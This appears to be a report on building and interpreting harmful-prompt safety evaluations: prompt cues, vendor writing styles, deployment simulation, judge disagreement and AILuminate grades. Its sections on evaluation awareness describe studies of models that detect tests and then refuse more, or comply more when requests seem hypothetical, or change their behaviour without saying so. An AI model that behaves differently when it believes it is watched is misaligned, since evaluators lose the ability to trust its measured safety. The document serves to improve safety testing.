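The rewriting changed other features of the requests along with the cues, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise comes from the cues alone. Separating the effects would take another version of each prompt with only the cues changed.

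Golchin and Wetter also write that even minimally capable attackers rarely use such open language, but they did not compare the prompts with chat logs. The logs that Creo and colleagues studied contain about 110,000 conversations in which the user's language was openly toxic, so some real users are blunt, though insulting a chatbot is different from announcing a crime. Counting how often phrases like "without getting caught" occur in real harmful requests and in AdvBench would help test Golchin and Wetter's claim.

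Golchin and Wetter work for a data company. This matters little for the measured rates, because others can repeat the experiment with the instructions and settings in the paper. It matters more for the claim that the prompts are unrealistic, which rests on their judgement. They also suspect that developers' private evaluations rely on similar cues, because the same models had scored as reasonably safe in those evaluations. But they tested no commissioned prompts, so a buyer has no reason to assume that paid data contains fewer cues than free data.

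Research on detecting malicious intent gives the argument some support. *The Illusion of Intent*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examined linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to decide whether a request is malicious. The paper measures them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious request above a random harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers removed the most telling words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

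That is far worse than guessing. A probe with no useful information would score about 0.5, but these ranked more than nine in ten pairs the wrong way round, perhaps because the words that remained were more typical of harmless requests. Whatever the reason, near-perfect results on the original test didn't prove that the probes had recognised intent. But chatbots don't use these probes to refuse requests, so the result doesn't confirm Golchin and Wetter's explanation of why models refuse.

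*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes often flag harmless professional questions because they contain sensitive biological terms. But it reports an AUROC of up to 0.9885 for probes on models trained to use ciphers, so some detectors still work when the visible text changes completely.

A client can test for both errors with pairs of prompts that use the same vocabulary but differ in intent, as *The Illusion of Intent* did with probes. A chatbot that refuses both prompts is probably reacting to the words. Developers have also started to test for harm that no single phrase reveals. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports improvements in severe scenarios where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

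### Why commissioned prompts tend to be explicit

A language model wrote AdvBench, but people hired to write prompts have their own reasons to use triggering cues. These reasons are inferred from how clients organise the work, not from experiments.

Writers take much of their vocabulary from the brief. A writer told to produce prompts about insurance fraud may well write "Help me commit insurance fraud". Someone who really wants to cheat an insurer is more likely to ask whether the company can find out when a phone was broken.

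Category quotas also favour the explicit version. A prompt counts towards the quota only if a reviewer or sorting program can identify its category, and "Help me commit insurance fraud" obviously belongs under nonviolent crimes. A reviewer could easily reject the question about the phone as harmless. The check that removes vague prompts may also remove some of the most realistic ones.

Time pressure and piece rates also encourage unrealistic prompts, because writers can add the word "fraud" in a second but need several minutes to invent a believable person with a broken phone.

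A client can weaken the incentive by having writers record the intended harm in a separate field, so that reviewers can check the category even if the prompt never names it. To test the inference, the client could give two groups of writers the same list of harms. One group would get category names and a tight quota, and the other would get descriptions of people and their goals, with more time. If the first group's prompts contain many more cues and produce a lower violation rate, the working conditions are making the model look safer.

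### Tests built from production traffic

A developer with millions of users can take prompts from real chats instead of inventing them. In the system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety, OpenAI said its recent models handled its older standard test set so well, almost perfectly, that the set no longer gave a useful signal. OpenAI therefore added a harder set with conversations from real use of its products.

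Prompts can be worded realistically without matching the mix of requests that users send. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the harder set was built around cases that existing models handled badly, and its error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI also publishes a forecast for ordinary use, which differs widely from the harder set's results for sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules.

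| Share of responses that break the rules on sexual content | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts from real chats | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Forecast for ordinary ChatGPT use | 0.05% | 0.07% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate is about 74 times as high on the hard prompts as in the forecast. The new model looks slightly safer on the hard prompts, but the forecast predicts 40% more violations in ordinary use. The drop on the hard prompts is small enough to be noise. The forecast rise passed a statistical test, but the test was lenient because it didn't correct for the number of categories OpenAI compared.

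The forecasts come from a method called deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues describe:

1. Researchers draw random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, along with everything that came before each message.
2. They discard the old model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Another model grades the new replies, and the share that breaks a rule becomes the forecast.
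4. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They looked at types of misbehaviour whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the hard prompts did so in 7, hardly better than chance.

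This is good evidence, though from only 13 cases, that a realistic mix of prompts predicts how often a model will misbehave better than a hard mix does. The simulation's advantage shrank when rates changed little. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Another benefit of replayed chats is that models rarely take them for tests.

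The method is a poor guide to rare misuse. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%

The simulation also stops after one reply, while a determined attacker would try something else after a refusal. Developers therefore still need commissioned prompts and skilled red teamers for subjects such as weapons.

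Tests from real traffic also raise privacy concerns. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. Programs removed names and other identifying details, and the researchers published only totals.

These precautions protect users but may distort the sample, since someone planning a crime has good reason to choose a temporary chat or refuse permission. Removing names may not be enough to protect users, because a message about a rare illness or a family dispute can still identify its author. The risk grows if a client sends real chats to a vendor as examples, because more people will read them. The client can instead make up examples and describe the patterns it sees in real chats, such as typical length, spelling mistakes and how often people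 give a reason.

Outside evaluators can't see private traffic, but public logs are a partial substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI's models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting rates of misbehaviour were, on average, within a factor of about three of the real ones. An error of that size would turn a true rate of 0.03% into an estimate of 0.01% or 0.09%.

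These estimates are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones but usually not to rank two similar models. In Williams and colleagues' tests with WildChat, the estimates identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. They were much less accurate for failures that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks. About two-thirds of WildChat conversations contain only one or two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

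A client without traffic of its own can still use WildChat as a free source of real wording for blind comparisons. Most of the messages are harmless, so the client has to search for the harmful ones. A toxicity filter will mostly return blunt requests and miss politely worded ones, so people also need to read a random sample of the messages it didn't flag.

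## Whether models can recognise a vendor's prompts

Even realistic prompts from one vendor can share regular features of wording, length or format, which make up the vendor's style. For example, one vendor's writers may explain who they are before every request, while another's may write single sentences with no errors. If a model reacts to the style as well as to the harm, its violation rate depends partly on who supplied the prompts, which is a vendor effect.

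### Two ways style can distort a score

A model may recognise a vendor's prompts because it was trained on others by the same writers. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 harmful prompts from vendor A, trains its model to refuse them, then buys another 1,000 from A as a test. None of the test prompts appeared in training, as the usual rule requires, but the same writers produced both sets and often begin with "Explain how a person could". The model may learn to refuse that opening. It would then refuse "Explain how a person could get into a cinema without a ticket" but give a plan to someone who types "how do i get into the cinema without paying".

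Some of the improvement on A's prompts will be genuine, because the model also learns which requests are harmful. The rest is a distortion that disappears when someone else words the request.

AILuminate's design could allow models to learn to recognise its suppliers' prompts, because the same three suppliers wrote both the official prompts and the practice set that developers can request. A developer that trained on the practice set could teach its model to recognise the suppliers' writing habits as well as the harms, and keeping the official prompts secret wouldn't prevent that. The reserve prompts wouldn't reveal the problem if the same suppliers wrote them, because the model would do well on those too. No developer is publicly known to have trained a model this way.

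Second, a model can recognise from the prompts' style that they are a test, even if it has never seen that vendor's work. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness". A model that classifies a prompt as a safety test may refuse it, then help a real user who wants the same thing.

The two explanations predict different results.

| What to look at | Familiarity | Recognising a test |
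|---|---|---|
| Vendors with low violation rates | Those the developer bought training prompts from | Any whose prompts look artificial |
| Models affected | Those trained on that vendor's prompts | Any that can spot a test |
| Harmless requests in the same style | More refusals | More refusals if they look like a safety test |
| The same harmful requests, reworded by another vendor | More violations | No change if the new wording looks just as artificial |

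### What AILuminate's plot by vendor can show

The only public data directly relevant to vendor style seem to be in Ghosh and colleagues' map of AILuminate's prompts, which also compares the vendors. They made the map with t-SNE, a method designed to keep texts with similar embeddings close together in a two-dimensional plot.

A map of prompt embeddings is a reasonable way to compare the subjects that vendors cover. If one vendor's prompts fill a region that the others leave empty, that vendor has probably written about something the others missed. But the map shows differences in style poorly, because the embeddings mainly represent meaning. A curt request in lower case and a formal one about the same fraud could appear close together.

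The t-SNE map reduces embeddings of hundreds of numbers to two dimensions, so vendors that overlap on it may still be easy to tell apart from the full text. Distances between far-apart groups on the map mean little. The map also contains no violation rates, so it can't show whether any difference between the vendors affects a safety score.

No public study appears to have identified the vendors of harmful prompts from their text, or compared a model's violation rates across vendors who worked to the same brief. MLCommons is well placed to do both because its prompts are evenly distributed and it has tested many systems. It could publish three violation rates per system, one for each vendor, without revealing any prompts or naming the vendors.

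### Traces of a source in other kinds of text

Research on web text suggests that a vendor could be identified from its prompts. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained classifiers to recognise which web dataset a passage came from. The classifiers worked well even on C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, which different teams had made from the same web archive with similar filters. If small differences in filtering leave a trace, different writers, templates and reviewers probably do too. However, a one-sentence prompt gives a classifier much less text to work with than a web page does.

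The same classifiers could also identify which collection a model had trained on from text the model wrote. So a source's features can survive training and show up in a model's behavior, as the familiarity explanation requires. But the study looked at models' writing, not at their refusals, which are what the familiarity explanation is about.

Vendors that draft prompts with a language model, openly or in secret, may also pass on that model's style. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), a simple classifier based on short word sequences identified text from ChatGPT and Claude with F1 scores of 0.936 and 0.920 on one dataset. F1 combines the share of a model's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that model that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Prompts from two vendors that use the same chatbot could be hard to tell apart. A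 developer might then train on one vendor's prompts, test on the other's and mistakenly believe the test was independent.

### Habits of individual writers

The best evidence for familiarity is older than today's chatbots. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to study three sets of language questions written by crowdworkers. A small group of people had written most of the questions in each set.

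They first trained BERT to identify the writer of a question, choosing between the five most productive writers and "other". Then they trained it to answer the questions, and compared its accuracy on a random selection of questions with its accuracy on questions by writers who were not in its training data. For this comparison they used five groups of five less productive writers from each set.

| Question set | Writers | F1 for recognising productive writers | Change in accuracy on unseen writers, in percentage points |
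|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 84 | 0.8 for the most productive | −23 to −12 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 132 | 0.76 to 0.91 | −10 to +7 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 380 | Below 0.5 | −5 to +3 |

On OpenBookQA, BERT did much worse with every group of writers whose work was not in its training data. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, and some of the measurements were noisy.

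A drop in accuracy on one writer's questions could mean that the writer asks hard questions. Geva and colleagues tested this by moving 10%, 20% or 30% of a productive writer's questions into the training data while keeping its total size the same. If the questions were hard in themselves, a few examples shouldn't help much with the rest. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, so BERT had needed exposure to the writer. On MNLI accuracy barely changed, so the differences between writers in that dataset came mostly from difficulty.

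In a safety test, the same effect would make a model look safer on prompts by familiar writers. The size of the effect is hard to guess, because today's models were trained on far more text than BERT and may depend less on any one person's phrasing. Refusing a request is also a different task from answering a quiz question.

A vendor also employs many people, whose personal habits may partly cancel out. MNLI had the most writers and the least concentrated authorship, and Geva and colleagues suggest that this made the model more robust. If the same holds for harmful prompts, a vendor with 60 equally productive writers is less of a problem than one where two people write half the prompts. But a house template, a strict reviewer or examples in the brief can make 60 people write alike.

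### Telling tests from real use

The second explanation works only if models can recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models do this. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation served a real need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

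The AUROC, here the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random transcript from real use, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model had the highest AUROC, so the problem is likely to grow.

Twenty of the test transcripts came from StrongREJECT, the set of harmful prompts by Souly and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at least 95% of these as tests, whichever question it was asked. GPT-5.4 labelled all of them as tests when asked whether a wrong answer would hurt anyone, but only 15% when asked about the motive behind the conversation. How often a model labels a harmful prompt as a test therefore depends a good deal on which question it is asked.

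These results don't show that models can tell a commissioned harmful prompt from a real one. Much of the real-use material is coding sessions and ordinary chats, so a model could score well on harmful prompts by labelling anything dangerous a test. Li and colleagues also counted 20 of Anthropic's red-team prompts as real use, although people had written them to attack a chatbot. To find out, a client would need to compare commissioned harmful prompts with harmful messages from actual users.

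In *EvalDetectBench*, six models each contributed conversations from real use, and the same six judged how test-like all the conversations seemed. The model that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. For instance, all six judges found conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. The 11.25% measures the effect of the replying model and should not be read as a vendor effect. The model doing the judging explained 27% of the variance, and 58% remained unexplained.

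The 11.25% figure concerns who wrote the replies, whereas a vendor writes the prompts. To separate the two, Li and colleagues cut each conversation down to the user's first message and one reply. With the original reply, the source explained 2.8% of the variance. When the judging model wrote its own reply, so that only the user's message differed by source, the figure fell to 1.0%. The prompts in these conversations therefore gave little information about the source. However, they came from people with coding problems, whom no company had trained to write in a certain way.

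*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) examined which features give a test away. Six small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, classified prompts as tests or real use and explained their choices, and a larger model sorted the explanations. In models under 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons given concerned format or obviously invented details. In the larger of the six, about 60% did, and about 35% were that the model remembered a known benchmark or had worked out what the prompt was for.

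Singh and Chaudhary then had software remove the telltale words from 200 prompts that models had confidently called tests. This alone changed the verdict in 48% of cases on average. The rate was 56% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 40.5% for the 12-billion version. If the trend continues in larger models, cleaning up a vendor's punctuation and stock openings will do little to hide a test, because models will recognise the request itself as one. That is a long extrapolation from six small models. The study also relied on the models' own explanations, which may not reflect what drove their verdicts, and it didn't measure refusals.

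### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested if nobody asks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models and found that each had an internal signal that separated tests from real use, with an AUROC above 0.7. But when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at most 6.1% of any model's responses contained even a weak hint that it suspected a test. The internal signal hardly predicted which responses contained these hints. How often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor measure of whether it has noticed one.

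Models often refuse more when they mention being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled 500 responses from Qwen3-32B, an open model, to each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused in 34.7% of the responses that didn't mention a test, 79.8% of those whose reasoning treated the prompt as a safety test, and 42.6% of those whose reasoning treated it as a user's test of the model's abilities.

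Some of that gap comes from the prompts, because the more blatant ones probably cause both suspicion and refusal. When every prompt has equal weight, the refusal rates are still far apart, at 38.8% and 73.6%. Zhuang and Aranguri picked these 55 prompts because they made the model suspicious unusually often, so the figures are a poor guide to an ordinary set. They also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning to see whether these caused the difference in refusals, but their paper contradicts itself about which kind of sentence led to more refusals.

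Other researchers change the model's internal activity directly, a method called steering. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, when Anthropic suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *igor ivanov's shortform* quotes a similar result from a later Anthropic report, where suppressing one such pattern led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior", while suppressing others had much smaller effects.

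These experiments are weaker evidence than they appear that awareness of a test makes models behave better. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified 5,000 neurons (small computing units) in the open model QwQ-32B that were unusually active or inactive while the model wrote about being tested. Holding these neurons at their usual level almost eliminated such remarks and also reduced refusals. But refusals also fell in responses that had never mentioned a test. The remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals.

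The same neurons also feed directly into the model's internal signal for refusing. When Feng and colleagues suppressed the neurons but preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals came back, while the remarks about tests stayed rare. Suppressing "awareness" in this model therefore partly suppresses refusal itself, and the Anthropic results could have the same problem.

Recognising a test can also raise the violation rate. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when the request was framed as hypothetical. On HarmBench prompts, 21 of 140 comparisons between framings showed a significant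 effect, compared with about seven expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. But hypothetical framing is also a common way to get around a chatbot's refusals, so the models may have been responding to that tactic rather than recognising a test.

A model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning contains no detected mention of a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. After they removed all detected remarks about tests from the models' reasoning, the gap in style between test-like and other tasks was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Because the researchers trained the models to do this, the result does not show that ordinary models do it.

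Together, these studies make it likely that some models refuse more when a prompt looks like a safety test. They don't establish how much more, and models sometimes refuse less instead. None compared prompts from different vendors. Familiarity is the first explanation to check when a model does suspiciously well on one vendor's prompts, especially if the developer has bought training data from that vendor.

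### A test for vendor effects

A client that has prompts from at least two vendors, with writer codes, can look for a vendor effect without new data.

1. Choose one hazard category and one persona, and take the same number of prompts from each vendor. Where possible, match the subcategories too. Otherwise a classifier may identify a vendor by its fondness for insurance fraud.
2. Train a classifier to predict the vendor from the text. Use some of each vendor's writers for training and different writers for testing.
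3. Compare the accuracy with chance, which is one divided by the number of vendors, as *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) does to tell language models apart. For three vendors, chance is 33%.
4. Put all the prompts to the tested model, and calculate a violation rate for each vendor. The judge shouldn't know who supplied a prompt.
5. Repeat step 4 on a reference model that has not been trained on any of the vendors' prompts.

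Step 2 needs separate writers because of what Geva and colleagues found. If the same people appear in both halves, the classifier can succeed by learning that one person always writes "pls". A high score on new writers suggests that the vendor's staff have something in common. The client can check this further by randomly assigning the writers to three invented vendors and repeating the exercise many times. If the real vendors are no easier to identify than the invented ones, there is no sign of a house style.

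Success in step 3 shows only that the vendor's prompts have a recognisable style. A model may recognise that style without responding any differently. Steps 4 and 5 show whether the score depends on the vendor.

Suppose a client has 4,000 prompts from each of three vendors and finds these violation rates:

| Vendor | Tested model | Reference model | Tested ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.20 |
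| B | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.20 |
| C | 3.8% | 5.5% | 0.69 |

The tested model breaks the policy a fifth as often as the reference model on prompts from A and B, but more than two-thirds as often on prompts from C. This suggests that the tested model is familiar with A's and B's prompts. The first column alone could also mean that C writes harder prompts, but for the reference model, C's prompts are harder than A's and easier than B's. With 4,000 prompts per vendor, the tested model had 40 violations on A's prompts, 48 on B's and 152 on C's, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

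The client can estimate what the score would have been without the familiarity. If the tested model's advantage on C's prompts had applied to all three vendors, its rates would be:

A: 5.0% × 0.69 ≈ 3.5%

B: 6.0% × 0.69 ≈ 4.1%

C: 3.8%

The average would be 3.8%, nearly twice the 2.0% that the client would otherwise report. This figure is rough because it assumes that safety training lowers every vendor's rate by the same proportion.

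The client should then ask the developer where it got its training prompts. If it bought them from vendors A and B, the case that the model recognises those vendors' prompts is strong. If it bought from neither, A and B may use the same subcontractor or chatbot as the company that supplied the training prompts.

Choosing the reference model is the hardest part. An open model released before the vendors wrote these prompts can't have trained on them, but it may have trained on the vendors' earlier work. The reference model also has to fail at a moderate rate, because if it refuses every prompt or none, all three vendors' prompts will look equally difficult. Using two or three reference models reduces the risk that the result depends on the quirks of one.

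An older reference model may also be worse at recognising tests. If A's and B's prompts look artificial and C's look real, a newer model could produce the same table without having seen any of them. To test this, the client can have C's writers reword 1,000 of A's requests, working from one-sentence descriptions of the harm rather than A's text. If the violation rate on these requests rises from about 1% to nearly 4%, A's wording was lowering the rate.

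The model may have responded differently because the wording was familiar or because it looked like a test. *StealthEval* can help separate these explanations. It uses a model's internal activity to score prompts on a scale from test-like to real, then has a language model rewrite them to look more like real use. If C's versions score as test-like as A's originals but still cause more violations, familiarity is the better explanation. The rewording costs about $3,300 at ten minutes a prompt and $20 an hour.

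A developer can run a more direct experiment, borrowed from Geva and colleagues. The developer adds a tenth of vendor C's prompts to the training data in place of the same number of others, then tests the new model on the rest of C's prompts and on prompts from a fourth vendor. If the violation rate falls sharply on C's prompts but hardly at all on the fourth vendor's, the model has learned something about C's prompts and little about harm in general.

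### Remedies and what they cost

The most effective remedy is to keep one vendor for final tests and never train on its prompts. Geva and colleagues advise using different writers for training and testing, and using different vendors also keeps the two sets of prompts from sharing templates and reviewers. The test vendor will probably charge more if it can't sell training data to the developer. With only one test vendor, the final score depends on one company's idea of a harmful request, and the tests miss whatever its writers overlook.

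Using separate vendors for training and test prompts becomes less effective over time. If the developer studies the failures in each final test and trains the next model to avoid them, it is indirectly training on the test vendor's style. The client then needs a new test vendor every few releases and can no longer compare scores directly over time. It can link the old and new scores by testing one model on both vendors' prompts at each change. The operators of a public benchmark can't control where developers buy their training data, but they could ask developers to name their vendors when they submit a model.

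It is cheaper to have the same writers produce harmless prompts too. Diao and colleagues included a harmless test set in SEAS whose language resembles that of the attacks. Similarly, a vendor could have the people who write about sneaking into cinemas also write about getting a refund for a ticket, in the same format and under the same persona. If a model refuses 15% of the harmless prompts in A's style and 3% of those in C's, it is probably reacting to A's style. In training, such prompts weaken the link between style and refusal, because the style also appears in requests the model should answer.

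Adding 1,200 harmless prompts to a set of 12,000 harmful ones would take 200 hours at ten minutes per prompt and cost $4,000. A reviewer also has to check that the added prompts are harmless under the client's policy. Writing them gives writers some relief from the worst material.

Giving all vendors the same definitions, quotas and examples costs almost nothing and makes a comparison of their violation rates fairer, because fewer of the differences between them will come from subject matter. A shared brief won't remove the habits of writers or reviewers, and it may replace three styles with one, because writers tend to copy the examples they get. A model trained on any one vendor's prompts would then be familiar with every vendor's prompts, and comparing the vendors would not reveal the problem. Clients can instead share the definitions and quotas but give each vendor different examples.

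The last option is to correct the scores afterwards. Biologists do this when laboratories or batches of samples give systematically different readings, and Li and colleagues adapted the method for *EvalDetectBench*. They grouped the real-use transcripts by conversation type and by the family of the model that wrote the replies, then shifted and stretched each group's scores to match the average and spread of scores for the judging model's own family.

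They gave the adjusted score a weight of 10% and the original 90%, because some groups were small and their averages unreliable. Even so, the correlation between the ranking of the six judges and the one obtained from each judge's own family rose from 0.83 to 0.89. The correction takes almost no time or money.

Correcting for vendors is riskier with harmful prompts. A violation is a yes-or-no result, so a client would have to adjust the vendors' overall rates, not individual scores. More seriously, the method treats differences between groups as errors. In the invented case, a full correction would change all three vendors' rates to the average of 2.0%, removing C's 3.8%, the only figure that revealed the problem. A client who corrects for vendors should use the reference model to estimate how difficult each vendor's prompts are, and publish each vendor's uncorrected rate next to the corrected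 total.

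## What safety claims the prompts can support

The table lists five claims that people base on a single violation rate, such as 0.7%, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it assumes about the prompts |
|---|---|
| The model violated the policy on 0.7% of these prompts | Each is a clear request that could produce a violation |
| It would do so on about 0.7% of new prompts from the same process | They are a fair sample of what that process produces, and the model has not trained on them |
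| It is safer than another model | They are equally unfamiliar to both models, and nobody used either model to select them |
| It is safe in real use | Their wording and mix match what users send, and the model does not treat them as a test |
| It resists determined attackers | They include attacks as good as a skilled person could devise against this particular model |

Prompts that support one safety claim may be useless for another. For example, ordinary chats are good evidence about real use but poor evidence about determined attackers.

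### The rate on these prompts

A result such as "the model violated the policy on 0.7% of these prompts" depends on the judge, meaning the judging model together with its instructions and threshold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, using five public benchmarks whose hazard categories all come from AI developers' usage policies. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and each benchmark's judge then rated the same answers to all five sets of prompts.

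The judge that comes with the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated 97.4% of the answers to the benchmark's prompts unsafe. The other four judges rated between about 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions judge marks almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while the strictest of the others requires specific harmful details.

For 8 of the 13 models, changing the judge moved the violation rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across judges and 9.9 across sets of prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Still, a client who pays for excellent prompts but chooses the judge carelessly may be neglecting the larger source of variation.

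Good prompts are easier to judge consistently. The violation rate varied across judges by about 11 points on the two sets whose makers selected specific, answerable requests, and by about 20 points on HarmEval, whose makers filtered for highly toxic prompts. Judges disagreed most in grey areas, such as a question about how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some judges penalised any substantial explanation, while others penalised only step-by-step help.

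Disagreement between judges matters most when violations are rare. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two language models to judge the responses of 21 open models. The judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests correlated at 0.990, but their estimates of violation rates correlated at only 0.356. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge found a violation rate of 0.11% and the other 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about responses that open with a warning and then give some help.

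One of the researchers read 50 disputed responses to see which judge was right, and reportedly agreed with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. Those figures can't both be correct if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, because the researcher could agree with at most one judge per response. The study is therefore good evidence that the judges differ, but not good evidence of which one to trust.

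*SSP-Bench* offers some evidence that model rankings depend little on the choice of judge. Two safety classifiers ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.86. (Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.) But the models' safe-response rates ranged from 51.7% to 99.4%, so a few borderline answers could hardly change the order. When a model's violation rate is below 1%, borderline answers may be most of what the judge flags. Developers who report very low violation rates therefore have the most reason to publish results from a second judge.

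### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons converts AILuminate's violation rates into five grades. All but the top grade depend on a reference system. Ghosh and colleagues explain that MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the higher of their violation rates as the reference.

| Grade | Rule | Violation rate if the reference is 2.0% |
|---|---|---|
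| Excellent | 0.1% or less, whatever the reference | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 1.0% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1.0% to 3.0% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 3.0% to 6.0% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6.0% or more |

A model's grade can fall when the reference rate drops, even if the model doesn't change. A model at 0.9% is graded Very Good against a reference of 2.0% but only Good against one of 1.5%. MLCommons intends this, because it wants expectations to rise as small open models improve. It also requires anyone who publishes a grade to state the benchmark version and to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete.

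The same rules apply in each hazard category, where the official set has only 1,000 prompts. A model can have one violation in a category and still be graded Excellent, but not two, so a single borderline answer can decide the grade. Category grades also count a harmful response under its prompt's category, even if the response belongs in a different one. If a defamation prompt leads a model to help with a crime, the violation lowers the model's defamation grade.

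Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the judge the largest source of error they have observed. They designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it raises many false alarms. They argue that the reference system suffers from the same false alarms, which greatly reduces the effect on grades. However, some of the effect remains. Suppose a model's true violation rate is 0.7%, the reference's is 2.0%, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses:

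model: 0.7% + 99.3% × 1% ≈ 1.7%

reference: 2.0% + 98.0% × 1% ≈ 3.0%

The model's rate rises from 0.35 to 0.57 times the reference rate, and its grade drops from Very Good to Good. A bad model with a true rate of 6.0% would instead benefit. Its measured rate would be 6.9%, or 2.3 times the reference rate, which would raise its grade from Poor to Fair. A flawless model would have a measured rate of 1%, so it could never be graded Excellent. The 1% is an assumption, but Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

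MLCommons designed the overall grade for people without technical training who need a yes-or-no answer to questions such as "Should I buy this system?" But Ghosh and colleagues state that no evaluation can guarantee safety, and the benchmark does not cover expert attackers, long conversations or several kinds of harm. A buyer can reasonably use a Poor grade to rule a product out, but a Very Good grade is not enough to approve one. The buyer also has to check that the product is the system MLCommons tested, because under MLCommons' rules a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) makes it an untested system.

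### New prompts from the same process

A client who reports a violation rate usually expects a similar rate if the same vendors write another 12,000 prompts to the same brief. The usual margin of error treats the prompts as independent, but one writer's prompts tend to resemble one another, so a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on others by that writer.

The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance increases the variance of the score. Suppose each writer produces m prompts, each result has variance v, and the results for any two prompts by the same writer have correlation r. The variance of one writer's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

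mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the prompts were independent, the variance would be mv. The design effect is therefore:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Suppose 60 writers each produced 200 of 12,000 prompts, and r is 0.02. The number of writers and the value of r are assumptions, not facts about AILuminate.

design effect = 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98

effective sample = 12,000 ÷ 4.98 ≈ 2,400

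The score is then only as precise as one from about 2,400 independent prompts. For a model with a violation rate of 0.7%, the 95% margin of error grows from 0.15 to 0.33 percentage points. If the reference rate is fixed at 2.0%, the limit for Very Good is 1.0%. The design effect widens the model's interval from 0.55% to 0.85%, which is entirely within Very Good, to 0.37% to 1.03%, which extends into Good.

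The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Writers | Prompts per writer | r | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin at 0.7%, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1 | any | 1 | 12,000 | ±0.15 |
| 600 | 20 | 0.02 | 1.38 | 8,700 | ±0.18 |
| 60 | 200 | 0.005 | 2.00 | 6,000 | ±0.21 |
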